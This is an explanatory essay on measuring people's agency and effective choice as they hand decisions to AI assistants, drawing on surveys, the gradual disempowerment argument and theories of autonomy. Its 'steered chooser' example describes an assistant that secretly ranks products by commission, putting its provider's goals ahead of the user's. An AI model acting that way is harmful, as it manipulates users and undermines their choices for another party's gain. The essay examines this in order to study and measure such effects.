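# Measuring a person's agency and effective choice as decisions pass to AI systems

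## What person-level measures of agency are and why they are wanted now

A person-level measure of agency assesses how far an individual sets their own goals and acts on them effectively. Psychologists, economists, political scientists and survey statisticians have built many such measures over several decades, for purposes ranging from studying pupils' motivation to studying women's standing within households. Most of these measures are older than AI assistants, and many rest on the once-safe assumption that if a person does not make a decision, another human does.

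An ordinary week can show where that assumption fails. Ana, an imagined office worker, uses an AI assistant at home. In one week it plans seven dinners, drafts replies to forty messages and picks six household purchases. Ana swaps one dinner, rewrites three replies and approves everything else with a tap. An interviewer then gives her a conventional questionnaire. She rates her control over her life at eight out of ten. She also says that she usually decides what the household buys and eats, so the interviewer ticks "respondent", since the only other options are a spouse or a relative. Both answers are honest, but neither shows that an assistant proposed fifty-three items that week and Ana changed four of them.

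She may have lost nothing by this, since people often hand chores to others and remain in charge of their lives. But the interviewer might have recorded the same answers from someone who could no longer feed a household without the assistant.

### Agency, choice, autonomy and delegation

Agency is a person's ability to set goals and act effectively on them. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar working definition: the capacity of people to "willfully shape their future by taking action in their environment". The word "willfully" excludes movements not driven by the person's values or aims, such as a spasm in Parkinson's disease, an example the paper borrows from Barandiaran and colleagues (2009). Activity alone is therefore poor evidence of agency. Ana's tap on the approve button looks the same whether it is the last step of a considered decision or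 something closer to a reflex.

Choice, which means picking one of the available options, is a narrower idea than agency. A person can make many choices and still have little agency, for instance if someone else fixed the options and none serves the person's goals.

Researchers use "autonomy" more loosely, sometimes as a synonym for agency and sometimes to mean independence from other people. The most useful sense for measurement is motivational autonomy, or acting for reasons one endorses rather than from pressure, reward or guilt. A person can delegate a task and still be autonomous in this sense. Ana acts autonomously if she hands the menu over to the assistant because she would rather spend her evenings painting. A colleague who uses the same assistant only because a manager tracks its use may not be acting autonomously.

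Delegation means letting another person or a system make or carry out a decision on one's behalf. The difference between making a decision and carrying it out is easy to overlook in practice. Ana delegates only an errand if she chooses fish and the assistant orders it, but she delegates the decision if the assistant chooses fish, even if she approves the result.

None of these definitions is generally accepted. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that any definition of agency will fail to match some people's intuitions, so a researcher who reports a rise or fall in "agency" has to state which definition the measure is based on.

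### Four kinds of measure

Researchers can measure a person's agency by looking at what they feel, what they report about decisions, how they behave, and what they can do when tested.

Measures of feeling are questionnaires about whether people feel in control of their lives, feel that their reasons for acting are their own, or believe that government would listen to them. Ana's eight out of ten is one such measure. Ana knows best how she feels, and the feeling is worth knowing for its own sake. But it may have little to do with her skills or influence. An assistant that works smoothly could well raise it, because she now has fewer chores and forgets to reply less often.

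In a typical survey about decisions, respondents report who normally decides in an area of life, such as large purchases or health care. These reports concern facts, so respondents can be wrong, and a researcher can sometimes check their answers against a partner's account or a written record. The answers also depend on the options offered. Ana's interviewer had no box for software, though Ana might not have chosen one if it had been there.

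Behavioural measures come from diaries, purchase histories and the logs that digital services keep. They avoid errors of memory, but they require a counting rule, and the rule can determine the result. If every approval in Ana's log counts as a decision, she made all fifty-three decisions that week, or 100 percent. If an item counts only when she altered it, her share is 4/53, or about 8 percent. The log also doesn't show whether Ana read the other forty-nine proposals and agreed with them or approved them without looking.

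In a test of ability, the researcher takes away the AI assistant and sets a task, such as planning a week of dinners within a budget, answering an awkward letter from a landlord, or comparing two insurance policies. The researcher then scores the quality of the work and the time it took. Only a test can show how well a person retains a skill they have stopped using. But tests are expensive, and a good score doesn't show whether the person ever gets to use the skill, because an employer, a bank or a public office may already have made the relevant decision.

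The four kinds of measure can disagree. Suppose that over two years Ana still rates her feeling of control at eight and still names herself as the decider, but she changes fewer and fewer of the assistant's proposals and comes to take twice as long to plan a week of meals on her own. A researcher who had only the interviews would report no change, but one who had all four results could see that Ana is content and is losing a skill, and could then ask whether she minds.

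Benchmarks such as HumanAgencyBench score AI assistants rather than people. For HumanAgencyBench, Sturgeon and colleagues put 3,000 simulated queries to 25 language models and graded six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions and leaving important life decisions to the user.

### Indicator, validity, reliability and sensitivity

An indicator is something researchers observe in place of something they cannot observe directly. Ana's answer of eight out of ten is an indicator of her control over her life.

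Validity is the degree to which an indicator reflects what it is supposed to measure. The survey question "Who decides what you eat?" has doubtful validity in a home where an AI assistant writes the menu but every answer option is a person.

Reliability is the degree to which an indicator gives the same result when nothing has changed. If Ana answers eight one Sunday and four the next, though the two weeks were alike in every relevant way, the question is unreliable.

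An indicator's sensitivity is how much it changes when what it measures changes. If Ana can no longer plan a meal but still answers eight, the question is insensitive to that loss.

Steady answers over time can reflect good reliability or poor sensitivity, and a researcher can't tell which from the answers alone. To check reliability, the researcher repeats the question after a short interval in which little is likely to have changed. Checking sensitivity is harder because it requires a case in which the researcher knows from another source that the person's agency has changed, and such cases are scarce when the change is slow.

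In a large survey, poor reliability is less of a problem than poor validity, because random errors average out. Suppose each person's answer varies at random with a standard deviation of one point on a ten-point scale. A one-point fall in Ana's answer then means very little. But the average over 1,000 people has a standard deviation of only 1/√1,000, or about 0.03 points, so a fall of 0.2 points in that average would stand out clearly. A larger sample does not correct poor validity, because 1,000 people in homes like Ana's would still tick "respondent", and the researcher would have a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

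An indicator can also change when a person has lost no agency. A count of the decisions Ana makes without help would drop on the day she installed the assistant, even if she kept full control of her affairs. A measure of agency has to respond when someone loses it but stay fairly stable when they only delegate a task.

### Why the question has become pressing

Automated systems were shaping everyday choices before anyone had an assistant like Ana's. Sturgeon and colleagues point to news and social media feeds, which rank posts to hold attention and lead people to scroll longer than they intended. A feed arranges what a person sees, but current assistants can also write replies and place orders, so people can now hand over decisions they used to complete themselves.

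Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that many small handovers of decisions to AI could add up to a lasting loss of human influence. A profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also called *Gradual disempowerment*, breaks the argument into six claims. Economies, governments and other large systems currently serve human interests tolerably well. They do so partly because they depend on people to vote, buy things, and supply labour and thought. A system that comes to rely on AI for these things will serve people less well. AI may still displace people from key roles, partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, and this may make the systems serve people even less well. Problems in one system can spread to others, as when powerful companies bend a government to their interests. People could therefore lose influence bit by bit, perhaps permanently,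 and in the extreme case this could end in extinction. The argument does not require an AI system that deceives anyone or seeks power.

Ana's shopping illustrates the mechanism on a small scale. Consumer demand is one way people keep companies responsive to them. When Ana accepts all six purchases her assistant picks, the demand that shops see reflects the assistant's ranking at least as much as her tastes. One household's purchases make no difference to a supermarket, but those of several million households with the same assistant would.

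In 80,000 Hours' account, the first companies and politicians to adopt AI succeed, and their success pushes competitors to follow. Difficulty appears later, when a corporate board tries to overrule its AI's advice and the share price falls, or when officials find that they do not understand a system well enough to change it. Individuals might follow the same course as organisations, though this is a guess. If they did, questionnaires about feelings would give their most reassuring results while the handover of decisions to AI was speeding up, and the first bad news would come when somebody tried to take a decision back.

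There are good reasons to doubt the larger argument, and 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely these scenarios are. Advanced AI might help people solve the problem. Disempowerment without scheming by AI systems might be real but fall well short of catastrophe, and a society managed by benevolent AI systems might suit people very well. Aristocracies also lost relative power during industrialisation, yet many individual aristocrats lived no worse for it. That example is some evidence against the prediction of harm, but it does not weaken the case for measurement. If people can lose influence while their living standards hold up or improve, data on income and life satisfaction cannot stand in for data on agency.

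Kulveit and colleagues call for metrics that track human and AI influence in the economy, culture and politics. Such metrics would describe whole systems. If the share of national income that goes to wages fell a long way, for example, we would still need information from individuals to know whether any particular person could run a household, change doctors or contest a refused loan.

Specialists in AI risk have begun to rate the loss of agency alongside better-known dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks, each rating severity only for the risks they knew about. For "loss of human agency and autonomy", 127 experts claimed relevant expertise,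 tied for the third-largest group for any risk.

These experts worked from a definition that covers both people who delegate key decisions to AI and AI systems whose decisions diminish human control. It lists possible results: people may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become "cognitively enfeebled". The definition therefore combines an act (delegation), a feeling, a life outcome and a decline in skill. No single measure could cover all four, and delegation is often harmless.

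For each risk, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. The panel gave each of the 24 risks, including loss of agency, at least a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, even assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Loss of agency was not among the five risks with the highest expected severity, nor among the five that experts most often named as a top concern.

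That lower placing is hard to interpret because the severity scale did not cover a person's ability to run his or her own life. Its ten areas included physical injury, financial loss, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, told experts to use the highest applicable level when a risk could cause several types of harm, so they had to rate lost agency by its effects in the areas the scale did cover. One expert cited financial losses above $10,000 from uses of AI that erode agency, and another cited suicides linked to daily emotional reliance on AI.

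Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that raters may find it easier to picture severe harm from a security failure than from gradual social change. They also found that overreliance on AI, a related risk, came eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth by severity. Risks outside an expert's own field may seem more concerning, or the experts may have been worried about something that the severity scale does not capture. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, though the second would make sense if the experts were partly worried about agency itself.

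The percentages also deserve caution because they summarise the beliefs of risk specialists, who in earlier research have often given extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with proven records did, and because the experts chose for themselves which risks they were competent to rate. Their written comments are in some ways more useful. One expert expected people to depend so heavily on a mass of interacting AI agents that nobody could simply turn it off. Researchers could test this prediction of lost ability on a small scale. Two other experts disagreed over who is primarily responsible. One said users, because practical protection depends on their critical thinking when they delegate, while the other said developers, because their design choices come first and set how much autonomy people keep. The dispute is partly about values, but measurements of individuals could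 inform the empirical part. If similar users' unaided skills held up under one design of assistant and faded under another, the case for holding developers primarily responsible would be considerably stronger.

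## When handing over a decision is a loss

People delegated important decisions long before software could make them. A patient lets a surgeon choose the technique, one spouse manages the family's money, and an accountant decides which expenses to claim. Few people in these arrangements have lost control of their lives. Knowing that Ana lets an AI assistant plan her dinners therefore doesn't tell us whether she has lost agency, and the same would be true if forty million people did it.

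The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposals for tracking gradual disempowerment rely on AI adoption figures, which do not separate the uses that empower people from those that disempower them. If everyone used AI to write all their code, programmers might be losing control of software, or they might just be building more of it. The post recommends supplementing adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with users. Signs to look for include people becoming less able to predict how a system will behave, reporting that they feel disempowered, or "rubber-stamping" an AI's decisions. A researcher can detect rubber-stamping by planting proposals that an attentive person would reject and counting how many are approved.

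Each of these signs can mislead. Most patients can't predict what a doctor will prescribe, and they consult one because they lack that knowledge. Prediction matters more when someone has a particular result in mind. The post contrasts an artist who can realise a specific vision with a person who prompts an image generator and picks from what comes out, which is closer to curating. Self-reports miss people who are content with very little control. A commenter on the post points out that planted errors mainly catch failures the tester already expects. They would miss an overseer who sees a problem but says nothing for fear of liability.

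When asked directly, people welcome some handovers and not others. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults, all of whom had used AI, on 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each respondent rated one randomly selected task per area. Respondents were more willing to hand over travel and communication than matters of mental or physical health, and they wanted less automation where they expected it to make an activity less fulfilling. In their written answers, many were happy for AI to do much of the work as long as they stayed involved or kept the final say.

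These preferences are about hypothetical tasks, and in practice having the final say can give a person little control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who receive too many approval requests may start approving them by rule of thumb, and so keep only nominal authority.

### Two accounts of autonomy

Philosophers disagree about what makes a choice a person's own, including the choice to let somebody else decide. Gerald Dworkin's influential account, which Samantha Vice (1999) examines in *Personal Autonomy*, has two conditions. The authenticity condition requires people to identify with their desires and values after critical reflection. The procedural independence condition requires that no influence has made this reflection "in some way alien to the individual". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Autonomy, ethical* gives the examples of psychological disturbance,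 manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning. Neither condition restricts what a person may value, so a nun and a professional gambler can both be autonomous.

Dworkin later required only the capacity for this kind of reflection. Vice objects that a person who never uses this capacity has no real control over the course of their life.

Joseph Raz's account in *The Morality of Freedom* also covers a person's circumstances. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, list his three conditions: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Raz illustrates the need for options with a man who has fallen into a pit. Nobody pushed or tricked him, and his mind may work well. He could satisfy both of Dworkin's conditions, but as the philosopher Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options*, he can't lead his life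 on his own terms because his circumstances leave him no meaningful choice.

### A contented servant, a trusting patient and Odysseus

In a 1973 example by Thomas Hill, the Deferential Wife buys the clothes her husband likes, moves cities for his career, and seldom forms interests of her own. She is happy and proud to serve him. If nobody threatens her and she has decent alternatives, she may be autonomous by Dworkin's conditions, since she can reflect on her deference and approve of it, and may have acquired her values through the same sort of upbringing as other people. Vice thinks cases like this count against the conditions. Her example is Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who she thinks meets both conditions but clearly isn't autonomous.

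Feminist philosophers disagree about whether such people lack autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), in the same encyclopedia, explains a drawback of saying that they do. If someone who freely and rationally chooses to live under another's authority can't be autonomous, then the word applies only to ways of life that are acceptable under a particular theory.

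In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Michael Garnett tries to accommodate both intuitions by calling the Deferential Wife "autonomously nonautonomous". He compares her to a soldier who has always dreamt of military life, enlists freely, and then is not allowed to leave her post. Both have second-order autonomy, meaning that they chose their kind of life, but they lack first-order autonomy within it. The wife lacks it because she treats the mere fact that her husband wants something, whatever it is, as a weighty reason to do it.

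A patient who tells the doctor to decide looks equally deferential. Garnett's answer is that the patient follows the doctor's judgement about the patient's interests, while the wife follows her husband's will. He separates the two with a story. A doctor recommends medicine X and leaves the room, and the patient then reads on her screen that she bears him a grudge, hopes X will harm him, and believes Y would be best. If he still wants to defer to her expertise, he should take Y. (Garnett accepts that deferring to someone's judgement can also undermine autonomy, but offers no theory of when it does.)

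The story also applies to AI assistants. Wheeler and colleagues note that a competent agent can still put its provider's commercial goals ahead of the user's interests. A shopper who accepts a recommendation that really depends on a sales commission is like a patient who takes X without seeing the screen.

Odysseus gives up control more completely than the patient does. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to free him, because he knows the Sirens' song will overpower his judgement. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, thinks the crew may keep him tied up even if he says he has changed his mind, since that is the change he wanted to guard against. Wall uses the same song as an example of an "enticing" option, which can reduce a person's autonomy even though it gives them more options. A handover that someone can't reverse for a while may therefore serve their agency.

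When people hand over a decision, it matters whether they can later take back the power to decide. John Stuart Mill held that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void because the seller gives up all future liberty in a single act. Dworkin replies that the seller might be right about his own interests, and that the better reason for voiding the contract is to preserve his liberty to make future choices. Dworkin also worries about other decisions that are far-reaching, potentially dangerous and irreversible, especially those, like taking addictive drugs, that may leave a person unable to make reasoned choices later. Learning chess is also hard to undo, he says, but it doesn't put a whole way of life at risk.

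### Four questions about a handover

These cases suggest four questions to ask whenever a person hands over a decision.

*Did the person choose to hand over the decision?* This question comes from Dworkin's conditions. The person has to know that they are handing over a decision, and nobody may have manipulated or pressured them into it, so clicking "agree" is not enough on its own.

*Does the result match what the person values?* It does for the patient with an honest doctor but not for the patient with a vengeful one. This question is about something close to what the economist Amartya Sen calls effective freedom, which means getting what one would choose, whoever carries out the choice. A match is not enough by itself. Wall describes a person who would get whatever they would have chosen but has no control over this, and he thinks such a life lacks something.

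Handing over a decision should usually count as a loss if the person can never take it back, as in Mill's example of someone who sells himself into slavery. It need not count as a loss if the arrangement is temporary, such as a cooling-off period, a one-year contract, or Odysseus being tied to the mast until his ship has passed the Sirens.

Raz's requirements of mental abilities and adequate options both raise the question of whether the person could cope after taking the decision back. Cancelling an assistant might take a minute, but the right to cancel is worth little to someone who would then forget to pay the rent. Coping can include getting help, so a person who can't fill in a tax return but can easily find another accountant would still cope.

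### Five test people

Five imagined people provide a way to check whether a measure can tell a loss of agency from mere delegation.

A retired bookkeeper willingly lets an AI assistant pay her household bills and choose her energy tariff. She reads the monthly summary and overruled the assistant in March. She could do the whole job herself tomorrow.

The dependent delegator gave his assistant the same job three years ago, just as freely, and he is delighted with it. When the service failed for a week, he couldn't work out which bills were due or how much he could safely spend, and he didn't know whom to ask.

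The nominal decider gets about thirty approval requests a day from her assistant, for things like dentist appointments, replies to her landlord and insurance renewals. She approves each within two seconds. She has the skill to handle them all herself, but she would also approve renewing her insurance at double the price if the assistant proposed it.

The steered chooser picks every purchase himself. His shopping assistant shows him three products out of several hundred and lists at the top the one that pays the highest commission. He believes he is seeing the best three.

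The excluded person uses no AI. She is looking for a flat, and the letting agents' software scores and rejects her applications before anyone reads them.

| | Chose it? | Result matches values? | Can take it back? | Could cope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing delegator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dependent delegator | Yes | Yes, as far as he can tell | Formally | No |
| Nominal decider | The assistant, yes; most single decisions, hardly | Unknown, because she doesn't check | Yes | Yes |
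| Steered chooser | No, he doesn't know of it | Only partly | Not until he notices | Yes |
| Excluded person | No | No | No | Yes, if a human would hear her case |

Adoption figures would wrongly count the excluded person as unaffected by AI, and they would not distinguish the person who delegates willingly from the one who is dependent.

### Who has lost agency

A person who willingly delegates a decision has lost nothing under any of these theories. A measure can also wrongly count delegation between people as a loss. Researchers designing a British survey of autonomy had to deal with this problem well before AI assistants were common.

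The excluded person has clearly lost something, yet she still meets Dworkin's two conditions, since she endorses her own aims and nobody has tampered with her reflection. Vice would also require competence, the ability to act on the results of reflection, and by that standard she has lost agency. On Raz's account, whether she has lost it depends on how many letting agents use such software. One automated refusal leaves her plenty of other flats, but if every agent in the city relies on the same score, she may no longer have an adequate range of options.

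If the steered chooser's assistant is manipulating him, he lacks independence on both Dworkin's account and Raz's. But shopkeepers have always steered customers by putting profitable goods at eye level, and Dworkin's approach needs a further account of which influences make a person's reflection no longer his own. A ranking by commission that the user mistakes for impartial advice is a strong candidate. A ranking based on his past purchases is a weaker one, though it could still narrow his choices without his noticing. Researchers have looked for such unnoticed influence in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant.

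The nominal decider is harder to classify. Dworkin's account concerns whole lives or long stretches of them, and Vice points out that an autonomous person need not examine their motives before every act. If the nominal decider once decided, after thinking it over, that she doesn't care which dentist appointment she gets, that decision covers hundreds of appointments she approves without reading, but not an insurance premium that has doubled. She has lost control to the extent that she would object to what she approves if she read it, and planting errors in what she is asked to approve is a reasonable way to measure this.

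Theorists disagree most about the dependent delegator. He chose freely and still approves, so he meets both of Dworkin's conditions. Wall distinguishes two conceptions of an autonomous life, and the delegator's life fits only one of them. The first requires only that a person chose their life autonomously, as the delegator did. The second, which Wall adopts, requires a person to keep making their own decisions. On this view, a free choice that uses up future autonomy involves a loss even if the chooser is happy.

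Wall also allows that people can close off options without harm, as many do when they marry, provided that enough remain. By that standard, a man who can no longer manage his bills but runs the rest of his life may have an adequate set of options. If he also could no longer manage his health, work and friendships, he would be much closer to the man in the pit, however comfortable he was. Under Garnett's theory, the man has second-order autonomy, but whether he has given up first-order autonomy depends on whether he relies on the assistant's judgement about his interests or obeys somebody's will.

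Everyone already depends on systems they couldn't replace, but this is less of a concern when it is fairly easy to tell if the system has failed. Few people can purify their own water, and hardly anyone thinks of this as a loss of agency, but you can see when the tap runs dry. It is much harder to tell whether someone is managing your money well if you have forgotten how to manage it yourself, so your satisfaction becomes weaker evidence that the results match what you value. One expert in the study by Saeri and colleagues imagined people delegating more and more to tools from the same two companies, thinking less critically as a result, and giving the companies' owners more influence.

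If agency is the ability to set goals and act effectively on them, the dependent delegator keeps his only while the assistant works, stays affordable and serves him faithfully. The willing delegator's agency doesn't depend on any of those conditions. That is a good reason to say the dependent delegator has lost something she has kept, even if he would make the same choice again.

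## Agency freedom and the options a person has

The dependent delegator's assistant pays his bills as he would want, but he can no longer pay them without it. Anyone measuring his agency has to decide how much each fact counts. Amartya Sen supplied much of the vocabulary for that decision in lectures published in 1985.

Sen, in *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, views people in terms of both well-being and agency. Well-being is how well a person's own life goes. Agency concerns all the goals a person has reason to pursue, including those that don't improve their own welfare. Sen holds that neither perspective can be reduced to the other. He also distinguishes what a person achieves from what they are free to achieve, and Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* describes how the two distinctions form a fourfold grid. Alkire (2008), in *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, gives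 the example of a person who volunteers late into the evening at a homeless shelter, whose situation can illustrate all four cells.

| | What she achieves | What she is free to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | How rested and healthy she is | How rested and healthy she could be if she put herself first |
| Agency | Whether the shelter stays open, along with her other goals | Whether she could keep it open, or reach her other goals, if she tried |

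Agency freedom, the bottom right cell, is a person's freedom to bring about whatever they value, whether or not it benefits them. The rows can therefore move in opposite directions. If the shelter offers her an extra shift, her agency freedom rises, but she goes home exhausted if she takes it.

Sen thinks a person's aims need careful assessment, so he does not count every whim. His followers usually write of goals that people "value and have reason to value". Researchers therefore face an awkward choice between asking people what they value and deciding for them which areas of life matter.

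### Control and effective power

Sen distinguishes two kinds of power over a result. A person has direct control when they make the choice and operate the procedure themselves, whether or not they succeed. They have effective power, or effective freedom, when the result is what they would have chosen and comes about for that reason, no matter who acts.

Sen's example, from a 1983 paper, is an unconscious patient who had wanted to avoid a certain treatment. The doctors withhold it even though they think this lowers the chance of recovery. The patient controls nothing at that moment, but Sen thinks the doctors have served the patient's liberty. He concludes that "to see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate".

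An AI assistant can put a healthy, conscious person in a similar position every day. Suppose Ana's assistant reliably buys what she would have chosen, including good products she would never have had time to find. Each purchase it makes reduces her direct control but increases her effective freedom. A single score for her agency would have to combine these two changes, so it would depend on how the researcher weighted them.

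In *Capability and Freedom*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2001) argues that a satisfied preference is not enough for freedom, since people can get what they want by luck. The preference must also be decisive, meaning that the outcome would change if the preference did. If Ana likes fish and her assistant orders it every Friday, her preference is decisive only if the assistant would order something else once she stopped liking it. Without this condition, Pettit points out, a prisoner could become free by learning to want to stay in prison. Social scientists call wants that have shrunk to fit what a person can get "adaptive preferences". They are a problem for any measure that only compares what people want with what they get.

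Pettit adds a condition that Sen does not state. Pettit argues that a person isn't free if their preferences count only while someone more powerful is willing to respect them. A servant with a kind master is unfree in this sense because the master could turn cruel tomorrow. Ana is in a somewhat similar position if the provider of her assistant can change its rankings or close her account whenever it likes. A firm contract or an easy way to switch to a competitor would reduce this dependence.

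None of this requires Ana to supervise her assistant closely. On Pettit's account, she can have "virtual" control, which means she goes along with an arrangement only because it gives her what she wants, and would change it if it stopped doing so. Most sensible delegation between people works this way. But virtual control fails if she cannot tell when the arrangement has stopped working.

### Why three simple axioms lead to counting

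Finding out what someone would have chosen takes a lot of work, and some economists have tried to measure freedom from the available options alone. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proposed three axioms for comparing sets of options, and *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) restates them. For two sets of options A and B, A ≽ B means that A offers at least as much freedom as B, A ≻ B means that A offers more, and A ~ B means that they offer the same amount.

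- Indifference between no-choice situations: all sets with a single option offer the same freedom, so {x} ~ {y}.
- Strict monotonicity: two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone, so {x, y} ≻ {x}.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare. If x is in neither set, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that the only reflexive and transitive ranking that satisfies all three conditions ranks sets by the number of options in them.

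A drinks menu shows why. By the first axiom, {tea} ~ {juice}. Independence lets us add coffee to both, so {tea, coffee} ~ {juice, coffee}. The first axiom also gives {coffee} ~ {milk}, and adding juice to both gives {juice, coffee} ~ {juice, milk}. Therefore {tea, coffee} ~ {juice, milk}. Swapping one item at a time like this shows that any two menus of equal length offer equal freedom.

For menus of different sizes, monotonicity gives {tea, coffee} ≻ {tea}. Adding milk to both menus gives {tea, coffee, milk} ≻ {tea, milk}. Since all pairs offer equal freedom, these three drinks offer more freedom than any pair. Repeating the argument covers menus of every size.

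Pattanaik and Xu call their own counting principle "naive"; it ranks sets of options by how many options they contain. Two of its axioms discard information that most people would want to keep, although all of the axioms look harmless. Klemisch-Ahlert imagines one option that brings good nutrition and full civil liberties, and another that brings starvation and severe restrictions. Under the first axiom, a person with only one of these options is equally free whichever it is. Together, the axioms also imply that a person who can choose between two ways of starving has more freedom than a person whose only option is a decent life.

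Independence handles trivial and near-identical options poorly. If a shop sells one white kettle, adding a second in a very slightly different white raises the count as much as adding the shop's first toaster would. Pattanaik and Xu wrote that the axiom's "major failure" is that it ignores how similar the alternatives are.

One repair is to give each option a weight and add up the weights, so that unacceptable options count for very little. But somebody has to choose the weights, and different weights produce different rankings. Klemisch-Ahlert shows that if we drop the first axiom and keep the other two, the rankings that satisfy them all agree only that a set offers more freedom than any smaller set it contains. We therefore can't tell from those two axioms whether Ana is freer with three good kettles or with four bad toasters.

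Klemisch-Ahlert instead proposes measuring the range of the options. Each option is a point in a space of measurable characteristics, such as price and capacity, and the range is the region these points span (their convex hull). A new option increases freedom only if it lies outside that region. Many near-duplicates therefore add nothing, but neither does a medium-priced kettle when a person can already choose between a cheap one and an expensive one, even if most people would buy the medium-priced one.

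### Five products drawn from two hundred

Suppose a shop sells 200 kettles and Ana's AI assistant shows her five. If she can buy only those five, the number of options she has drops by 97.5 percent. If she can open the whole catalogue with one tap, she still has 200 options, even if she never opens it. Neither count depends on whether the five kettles are any good.

The range of options is a slightly better measure. Judged on price alone, a shortlist of kettles running from £15 to £120 has the same £105 range as the full catalogue, while five kettles priced between £48 and £52 have a range of £4. A researcher could therefore tell a varied shortlist from a narrow one, but every kettle on the varied shortlist might still earn the assistant's provider a commission.

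Measuring effective freedom requires an experiment. The researcher could give shoppers plenty of time to pick a favourite from all 200 kettles, then check how often it appears on the five-kettle shortlist the assistant would have given them. Five kettles drawn at random would include the favourite 2.5 percent of the time. If the assistant's shortlist included it 80 percent of the time, most shoppers would lose little by using the assistant and would save an afternoon. To apply Pettit's condition, the researcher would then have shoppers ask for a quiet kettle instead of a cheap one and see whether the shortlist changes to match.

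Sen argues that even when people get the result they most want, it also matters to them that they could have had something else if they had wanted it. Standard consumer theory, as Pettit explains, implies instead that a shopper loses nothing when every option except their favourite disappears. On Sen's view, Ana is better off with the shortlist and the catalogue than with the shortlist alone, though the difference may be small for kettles and large for jobs.

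### From theory to survey questions

Few household surveys could run such an experiment, so researchers ask people questions instead. Most of the questions concern direct control. Alkire observes that when a survey asks who usually decides, the answer doesn't show whether a person who leaves the decision to somebody else is happy to do so.

A useful follow-up question is whether the person could make the decision if they wished to. Judge and Walton, in *Concepts and Measures of Agency, Empowerment, and Related Issues*, suggest a scale of answers from "to a very high degree" to "not at all". Someone who doesn't make the decision is probably delegating it if they could make it, but may be living under another person's authority if they couldn't.

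Solava Ibrahim and Sabina Alkire used this kind of follow-up in a shortlist of questions that they published in 2007. They wanted a set that was short enough to add to ordinary household surveys and would allow comparisons between countries. It asks people:

- how much control they feel they have over everyday personal decisions;
- who makes particular household decisions, and whether they could make their own if they wanted to;
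- why they act as they do in particular areas of life, for a score called the Relative Autonomy Index;
- whether they would like to change anything in their lives, and who would contribute most to the change;
- whether people like them can change things in their community.

The fourth item comes closest to agency freedom, because the respondent names the goal. In the others the researcher has largely decided what matters.

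Tinonin's *Constructing validity for capabilities-related indicators* reports a 2010 trial of a related survey module from the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, with 136 women in a village in Uttar Pradesh, India. Interviewers spoke to each woman alone while colleagues used a separate questionnaire to interview her mother-in-law or another relative elsewhere in the home. The women's agency freedom varied from one area of life to another, and women who ranked high on resources tended to rank lower on empowerment. A study of one village can't establish a general pattern, but this result is a reason not to use resources as a substitute measure of agency.

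Alkire explains how counting possessions can mislead, using the example of two people who own the same amount of land and the same tools. One loves farming, while the other would like to play the guitar in the city but stays because of ageing parents. A count of their possessions would treat them as equal. An AI assistant is also a tool, so a survey that recorded only who had access to one would reveal very little about who could reach their goals.

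### Setting a goal, believing in it, acting on it

In *Measuring Women's Agency*, Donald, Koolwal and colleagues (2020) considered earlier frameworks disorganised and incomplete. They divide agency into goal setting, perceived control and ability, and acting on goals. Decker, Donald and Pierotti illustrate the framework in *Measuring Agency* with Fatou, a street vendor in Dakar who sells out of beignets every day. She decides she wants a bigger business, believes she can manage it, and hires someone to help with the morning baking. If any of these three parts had been missing, her business would have stayed as it was.

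In a workshop talk, Donald (2020) gives example questions for each part of agency. For goal setting, people rate their agreement with statements like "I regularly set goals" in a named area, or describe their goals so that researchers can grade how specific they are. For perceived control, people rate how much choice they have over how their lives turn out. For acting on goals, surveys mostly rely on the standard questions about who makes household decisions.

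Option counts leave out goal setting, which is also the hardest part of agency to measure. Decker and colleagues point out that people absorb social expectations, for instance about which trades suit women, and may then sincerely describe the resulting goals as their own. AI assistants could add another source of such goals. If an assistant suggests that Ana save £250 a month for a new kitchen and she agrees, she can give an interviewer a specific goal. Her goal-setting score would rise whether she had always wanted a new kitchen or had never thought about one.

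It also matters whether people want to make a given decision. MAGNET's *goal setting and decision making* lists newer survey tools from a project on measuring gender equality, one of which covers people's preferences about decision-making. Combined with the follow-up question about whether they could decide, these answers would help to distinguish people who delegate a decision from people who are excluded from it.

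### Whether choosing matters in itself

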